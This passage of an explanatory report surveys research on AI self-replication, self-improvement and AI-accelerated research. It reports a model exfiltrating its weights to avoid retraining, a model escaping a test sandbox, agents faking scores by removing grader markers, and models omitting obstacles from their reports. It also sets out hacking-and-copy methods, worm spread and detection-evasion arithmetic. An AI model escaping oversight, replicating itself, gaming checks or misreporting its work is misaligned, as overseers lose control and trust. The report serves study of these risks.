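- Replicating onto compute means installing and starting a copy on a new system.
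- Persistence means keeping access to that system and staying out of human control.

The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of those it also did so on the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score about 52% if attempts are independent. The measure is fair if failure has no consequences, but not if the first failed attempt alerts a defender.

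Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use, and struggled to extract well-protected weights or set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models could not yet do everything autonomous replication requires.

The institute treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that cannot do one of the steps probably cannot replicate, while a model that can do each step may still fail to do them in sequence. A model with an independent 80% chance of success in each of the four areas would complete all four in about 41% of attempts. But the scores may understate ability, because some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

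Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable. The institute's announcement gives 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another, with seven models. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, gives 201 tasks and five models.

The institute reported in December 2025 that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety group Palisade Research. RepliBench's finding that models could not replicate is therefore a poor guide to newer models.

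### Breaking in and installing a copy

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, tested breaking in and copying together. Most runs used two containers on a GPU server. One held the AI agent, and the other ran a web application with a planted flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break into the second container and install a complete AI system there. Nobody helped the agent during a run, and the researchers counted the run as successful if the installed model answered requests.

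| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies ÷ runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 ÷ 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 ÷ 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 ÷ 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 ÷ 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 ÷ 37 | 16% | 14% |
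| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 ÷ 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 ÷ 36 | 33% | 15% |

The highest rate, 81%, is for installing a different model's weights, not for self-replication. Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models run on company servers and cannot reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. This shows that they can set up an AI system on a machine they have broken into, which is most of what self-replication requires.

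Progress was fast. The Opus models got better at making working copies, while their success at breaking in stayed about the same. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and left 29 working copies. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, in 132 runs without a refusal.

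The researchers then tested whether copies could copy themselves. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and used it to attack a second target, then repeated the process for a third. The success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not prove that copies get worse.

They also ran a continuous chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction on the first machine, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to the second, that copy made another on the third, and the copy on the third made one on the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention. A single chain shows that the process can repeat, but not how reliably.

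### What the researchers provided

The tests provided many of the things that a replicating system would have to obtain for itself.

| Outside input | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | AI Security Institute | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | To replicate | A separate one for each task | To break into a named machine and install a copy |
| Access | Sign-in details | Simulated services, some with identity checks | One planted, easy flaw in each target |
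| Processors | A GPU in the target | Simulated cloud rental in some tasks | One or two GPUs in each target |
| Defence | None, apart from a time limit | Security measures of varying strength in some tasks | None |

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, objected that such test environments are "like soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he told the Guardian even moderate monitoring could make the outcome far less alarming. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Michał Woźniak, another independent expert, found the work interesting but saw no reason for serious concern, according to Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*.

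Air and colleagues concede much of this. They say they measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it tends to, and did not test whether it can find targets on the open internet. They argue, however, that the copying could be hard to notice because large transfers are routine among organisations that run AI models, each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

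Both sides are partly right about detection. A transfer of 100 gigabytes would stand out on an ordinary office network, but few office machines could run the model. Servers with suitable GPUs are more likely to be in places where such transfers look normal. Still, their owners have a reason to notice unexplained use, since the machines Palisade used cost $1 to $8 an hour to rent.

The evidence on whether AI models are inclined to copy themselves is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out of the test environment in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This behaviour seems to depend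 heavily on the situation. A system that someone deliberately releases to copy itself would not need this inclination.

### When copies multiply

A high success rate does not guarantee that copies will spread. If each copy makes a attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

average number of new copies per copy = a × p

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If each copy makes two attempts and 81% succeed, the average is 1.62, and a single copy would lead to about 124 copies in the tenth generation. If only 33% succeed, the average is 0.66, and the line would usually die out after producing an average of about three copies in total, counting the first.

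These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same in every generation. Even then, the line with an average of 1.62 has about a 5.5% chance of dying out. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent. One security update could block every copy at once, and early copies may use up the easiest targets.

The 81% rate also could not last in Palisade's set-up, because Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds in 19% of attempts. With two attempts each, Qwen copies would make an average of 0.38 new copies, so each generation from the second on would be smaller than the one before.

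The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs 17 attempts to make more than one new copy on average, which takes 17 hours at an hour per attempt. A copy that ran undetected for 10 days could make 240 attempts and about 14 new copies, if it could find 240 machines to try. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

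### Tests since May 2026

A larger test followed in June. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model that can run on one GPU. They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices, all with common security flaws, and let it run for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

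This is stronger evidence of spread than Palisade's chain, because the worm had to find its way through a varied network and did so repeatedly. But many of its copies were incomplete. Only machines with GPUs ran their own model, and copies on other devices relied on those machines for reasoning, so they lacked part of what they needed to make further copies, even though the network as a whole had everything. The team has restricted access to the worm's code to prevent misuse, which makes the result harder for others to check.

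In October, two researchers at Anthropic studied whether AI models could replicate on cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models could soon spread among household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. In their tests, a 9-billion-weight model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

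A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in a simplified test. It spread to all eight target machines in four of five runs and to seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report. It installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, so this result has the same limitation as Palisade's result for Opus. The targets were emulated devices that required no authentication, according to Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report.

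If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. The copies might still not be very powerful. The researchers had to split one 26-billion-weight model across 15 TV boxes to run it, and it produced about one word or word fragment every two and a half seconds. Volny reports their estimate that a network of hijacked devices as large as Kimwolf, which infected about two million, could run some 133,000 copies. Together, these would have at most the computing power of about 40 data-centre GPUs. The population would double only every few days, but it would have no central server that anyone could switch off.

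Hintze tested a method closer to von Neumann's design, in which a model trains its offspring instead of copying a file. The model writes a text that is both the program for training a new model and the data the new model learns to reproduce. A tiny model with about 1.2 million weights replicated this way for three generations, and 14 or 15 of every 20 texts it produced were exact copies. Another AI system wrote the first text, and a separate program ran each step. Hintze found that a large language model could not yet reproduce by training its offspring, for technical and economic reasons.

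### Outside the laboratory

Self-copying by open-weight models counts as demonstrated. Palisade lists what it supplied and has published its code and records. In its chain, each new copy contained the weights and scaffold and made another copy. The copies still depended on computers that people had built, powered and connected.

No one has demonstrated an AI system that can keep spreading through machines that weren't prepared for it while defenders remove its copies. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, no one had spread a language model this way "in the wild". According to Volny, as of October Anthropic had not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. Air and colleagues describe an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited real security flaws and escaped a restricted test environment, but it did not copy its weights.

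## Whether an AI system has improved itself in an experiment

A copy of a model is no better than the original. Five questions help in judging claims that an AI system has improved itself.

- Which part changed: the scaffold, the weights, the training method or the chips?
- Who chose the goal and the test?
- What stayed fixed?
- Do the gains hold on tasks that played no part in the search for improvements?
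- Is the improved system also better at making improvements?

The last question is the test for recursive self-improvement, but a system that fails it may still be a much better product.

### From proof to trial and error

The strictest version of the idea is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, meaning how well it is expected to do at its goal. It would not adopt a change based on test results alone.

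Nobody can supply such proofs for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests on code, which sounds useful but might confuse an agent whose model learned to work with different tools. A proof would need an exact description of how the model behaves on future tasks, which no one has. This problem is separate from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system. Li, Li and Li (2026) caution against treating that theorem as a direct limit on AI.

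Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a scaffold with two tools. It then repeats four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
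3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. A testing program scores the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one. The weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive did not change.

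The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that also guided the search, so results on other tests are more informative. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best agent from a separate Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%. The new scaffold also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not used during the search, solving 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks compared with 19% for the original agent.

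The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own scaffold, the code around its language model, but did not change the model itself. People chose the tests, the gains carried over to new tasks, and the team released the code for others to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computing power.

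### Changing how models are trained

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, improved code used to train the Gemini models it uses. People write a starting program and an evaluator that scores any version of it. The Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The evaluator runs the edited programs, and the most promising become starting points for more edits.

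One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on the chips that train Gemini. It found better rules for splitting large multiplications into pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut its running time by about 19%, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Total training time fell much less because the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it. The team searched for rules using half of a collection of real matrix sizes and tested them on the other half, so the speed-up is unlikely to be limited to the sizes used in the search.

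Here the loop passed through the whole company. Gemini proposed the code, engineers put it to use, and a later Gemini trained slightly faster. But faster training does not by itself make the later model better at writing kernels. The team described the gains as moderate and said that each turn of this loop took months. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the stage AI had reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

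An experiment at Amazon changed a model's weights. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had AI agents carry out the post-training of Nemotron, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights. Post-training is the stage that teaches a model particular skills after it has learned from a large body of text. The goal was a high score in a public NVIDIA competition made up of logic puzzles. Each round had four steps:

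1. Eight identical coding agents each received a fresh copy of a training pipeline that people had built and checked.
2. One agent ran the pipeline unchanged to measure random variation. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data.
3. Another agent compared the results with the competition's leaderboard and wrote a report.
4. A supervising agent used the report to rewrite the instructions for the next round, under rules that it could not alter.

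People did not intervene between building the pipeline and submitting the final model. The agents tracked an internal test score as well as the leaderboard score.

| Round | What the agents concentrated on | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The pipeline people had built | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining the changes that worked | 0.84 | 0.84 |
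| 3 | Raising the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes likely to help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score by nine points, mostly by training the model on the type of puzzle it was worst at, but the leaderboard score rose by only one point. The supervising agent then told the others to stop trusting the internal score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell and the leaderboard score rose by another point.

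Shi and colleagues consider this change of strategy their most important result, because the agents noticed that they were pursuing the wrong measure. That is impressive, but the agents noticed only because they could see an outside score and people had given them a rule that the leaderboard was authoritative. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, meaning that it comes from tasks kept out of the search, but the agents used it to decide what to try next. This made the leaderboard less independent than it appears, and a fresh set of puzzles would have been a better final test.

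The experiment also limited how far one round could build on another. Every round started from the original pipeline and the same model, and only the instructions and a list of findings carried over. The newly trained Nemotron did not become the researcher in the next round. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, failed because unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes. Shi and colleagues report a single campaign, which nobody had repeated, and they had not decided when to release the code. They also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

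### Changing the chips

Better chips could speed up every later model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuit designs for its own chips and AMD's by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Performance here mostly means speed. Area is the amount of silicon a circuit occupies, and smaller circuits cost less to make.

"Up to" means 14% was the best result, not the average. The effect on a whole chip depends on how much of it the circuit accounts for. If a circuit contributes a tenth of a chip's power use and area, improving it by 14% improves the chip by about 1.4%. The combined measure can also rise when one quantity gets worse, as long as the others improve enough.

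A model can improve itself through chip design only if it proposes a change to a circuit, design software confirms that the circuit still works, a factory makes the chip, and the chip helps produce a better model. The last two steps are slow and depend on other companies.

OpenAI's chip Jalapeño shows how the last step can fall short. In its account of the chip's first results, OpenAI says that earlier models helped design it and that the latest ones are speeding up work on its software. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Jalapeño is not designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others. The chip could help indirectly by making it cheaper to run the AI systems that assist with research, but their successors would still have to be trained on other chips.

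### How false gains arise

A system can appear to improve when nothing has changed except its score. The simplest cause is keeping the best of many noisy results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when every proposed change is worthless. Suppose a loop tests an original system and then N changed versions, each with an independent random error in its score, and accepts a version whenever it beats the best score so far. By symmetry, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on:

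expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

If 99 changes are all worthless, the loop still accepts about four of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the system's true score. On a test with a standard deviation of 3 points, the system would appear to have gained about 7.5 points. Retesting the best-scoring version on new tasks would show an average gain of zero.

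Luck of this kind cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole gain on SWE-bench. If all 80 changes were worthless, a 30-point rise would require scores with a standard deviation of about 12 points, but chance on a 60-task test produces at most about 6.5. But the gain on Polyglot was nearly a third smaller on a wider test. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225, which includes those 50. If the agent again scored 38% on those 50, it scored about 29% on the other 175, still twice the original agent's score.

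Overfitting occurs when a system adapts to the questions on a test rather than to the skill the test is meant to measure. The third round of Amazon's experiment is a likely example, because the internal score rose sharply while the leaderboard score barely changed. A held-out test exposes overfitting only until researchers use it to choose between versions of the system, because the system can then overfit that test too.

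A system can also exploit the scorer, gaining points without doing the task. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine project, reported a side experiment on agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. Chen and colleagues describe a system in which a model judged its own answers. It accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

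Even on new questions, a model that judges both the practice answers and the final ones can make the same mistakes about both. Using a different model as judge may not help, since models from other families accepted the same wrong answers in the self-judging experiment. The most reliable check is a scorer that works differently, such as a program that runs the code or a panel of experts.

To guard against a lucky run, researchers have to restart the whole loop from the original system several times and see how often it produces a gain. Retesting the final system is not enough, because a lucky sequence of changes may have produced it. Repeating the loop is slow, since one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. As a control, researchers can run the loop with scrambled feedback to measure how much of the apparent gain comes from selection alone.

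Few researchers do all this. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies in which researchers call their own systems recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, the researchers tested the result on tasks that played no part in selection, and in 22% they ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes independently. An AI assistant did most of the first reading and made more mistakes than the human reader who checked a sample. In that sample, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

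### Whether the improved system is a better improver

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine should get better at improving itself as it gets better at coding, because rewriting its own scaffold is a coding task. To test this, they compared the machine with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that updating the agent that makes the changes helps over a whole run.

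The experiment does not show that a later agent is a better improver than an earlier one, because the two were soon working on different agents. Suppose an early improver adds 10 points to one agent's score and a later improver adds 80 to another's. The two improvers are equally good if any improver would add 10 points to the first agent and 80 to the second, because the difference then comes from the second agent being easier to improve. Watching more rounds of the same run does not settle which improver is better.

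Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then test what each produces:

improver gain = average gain from the later improver − average gain from the earlier improver

If the later improver adds 12 points to the starting system's score and the earlier one adds 8, the improver gain is 4 points. To show that improvement is speeding up, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the improver gain keeps growing. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made a related comparison, usually with a favourable result, but only four used identical starting systems and equal budgets.

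Newer systems aim more directly at this ability. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores, so an agent with a mediocre score can be kept if its descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. Those edits may not improve the procedure, so these systems need the swap test too.

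### The five-level scale

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposes a five-level scale for how much of its own improvement an AI system directs. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers uploaded it on 10 September 2026 and that it has not been peer reviewed. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at Level 1 carries out improvement procedures that people designed, and at Level 2 it chooses how to improve itself. At Levels 3 and 4, it also works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after people start using it. At Level 5, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

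The preprint counts only improvements that last beyond a single task and pass to successors, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify. The four experiments belong near the bottom of this scale.

| Experiment | What the AI system decided | What people decided | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Which edits to propose | The program to improve, the evaluator and the search method | 1 |
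| OpenAI's circuit designs | Which circuit changes to propose | The chips and the measure of quality | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Which features to add to its own scaffold | The tests, the model and the rules for choosing parents | 2 |
| A-Evolve-Training | Which training changes to try and what to look for next | The pipeline, the competition and the overall rules | 2 |

A-Evolve-Training shows a small degree of Level 5 behavior because its supervising agent revised how the other agents searched, though only for one model and one competition, and within rules that people had set. The levels measure independence rather than usefulness, so a Level 1 system that speeds up a company's main training run may matter more than a Level 2 system that improves a small coding agent.

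People set the direction even in systems that run long loops on their own. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes and tests changes to training data, model designs and learning methods. Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

### What counts as the "self"

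Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training lead to full recursive self-improvement. In UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, he points out that systems have improved through feedback for decades, for example in evolutionary computing. He thinks it is much harder to build an AI that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

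Bentley is right that feedback loops are not new, and none of the four experiments comes close to the system he describes. But his standard is very demanding because it requires closure as well as improvement. A system could become better at improving itself while still buying its chips, although its dependence on outside suppliers would limit how fast and how far it could improve.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the scaffold. In Amazon's experiment, one set of agents improved a different model, so the "self" has to include the agents, the model and the instructions passed between rounds. For AlphaEvolve, it has to include Google's engineers and data centres. It is easy to exaggerate a claim of self-improvement by counting all of Google as the system when adding up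 the gains, but only the software when listing the outside help.

Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop tends to break down. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas unless something else supplies variety. The experiments partly support him. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it kept only its latest agent instead of a varied archive, and Amazon's agents needed an outside score to discover their mistake. But the archive was an ordinary program, which suggests that a scaffold can supply some of the variety.

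The main reply to both critics is that a loop can compound even if the AI does only part of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers can form the loop together, as long as the gains from one cycle help produce the next, so recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) objects that improving components under human direction is radically different from a self-sustaining process. Both can be true, because a loop that depends on people can still speed up, even though it would stop without them.

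*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such a loop as a whole research organisation. It identifies three quantities that determine the pace of progress: how much a better AI raises research productivity after losses along the way, how much harder the next improvement becomes, and how long a gain takes to return as faster research. If each new AI model makes researchers 4% more productive but the next equal improvement takes 6% more work, progress slows even though the AI helps more each time. If the two figures were reversed, progress would speed up, at a rate that depended on the delay.

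If each new Gemini model cut the remaining training time by another 1%, matching AlphaEvolve's result, ten rounds would reduce it by just under 10%. At several months per round, that would take years.

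## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The largest self-improvement loops involve whole AI companies. These companies publish figures on how strong the loops are, but the figures measure four different things.

- The share of code written is the fraction of a company's new code that AI produces.
- The share of tasks completed alone is the fraction of the jobs people give to AI agents that the agents finish without help.
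- The speed of research is how much research the company gets through, compared with what it would manage without AI.
- The speed of progress in capabilities is how fast the company's models get better, usually in points a year on an index of test scores.

AI can write 80% of a company's code while the company's models improve only slightly faster. A research project might take 100 days: 10 to write code, 30 to decide what to try and interpret the results, and 60 to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, coding falls from 10 days to 2, so the project takes 92 days and research runs about 9% faster. If half of the company's progress comes from research and half from buying more chips, its models improve about 4% faster. A company that used to gain 15 index points a year would now gain about 15.7.

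### Code, tasks and running time

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has been accepted into the company's shared code base, a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. In March 2026, METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in one popular benchmark.

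Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a real gain in research. Suppose every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. If writing code took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that either much of the new code is of little use or researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work.

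If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, and the time spent on other work stays the same, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa concludes that under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs for the same job. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human did.

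Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they could be too high if the models overrate their own work.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, spread over several agents working at once. The figure includes time spent on failed approaches, so it doesn't measure research output, although Fortune (2026) described it as "more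 than three days of research output" for each human day.

OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", according to Gear Live (2026). People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely with the kind of work.

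| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The second and fourth rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

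OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks that researchers give agents. The effect could be large. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of their work, their overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. A fairer test would give each new model the same tasks.

### What researchers think the help is worth

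In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, compared with 0.5 in May.

A survey of 101 research staff comes closer to measuring the speed of research. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If those answers are accurate, 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, so agents make each person's labour about two thirds more valuable. Likewise, having the agents is worth as much as having about 43% more computing power. These gains are much smaller than the elevenfold rise in running time, and they rest on answers to hypothetical questions.

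The researchers still credit people with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), they credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

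Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research from outside the AI companies in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two projects that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the projects, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account that agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction.

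### OpenAI's "High" rating

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. Its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the threshold.

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model can therefore be rated High without being able to run the whole research process itself.

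OpenAI used one group of tests to decide whether the models met the High threshold and reported other assessments for information only. A poll in its November research update was also worded similarly to the threshold. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll covered only a small group of OpenAI's own staff and did not measure how much faster they work.

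The system card also gives a reason to keep checking the agents' work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the card's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an agent does not mention that an experiment went wrong, a researcher may build on a false result.

### Anthropic's pace of progress

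In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. In May, METR criticised the argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* for relying heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do such research by itself.

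On 22 September, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, which Anthropic had invited to look at its internal data, published an assessment on 5 November that put the pace at about double. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models.

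METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It examined test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the result at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

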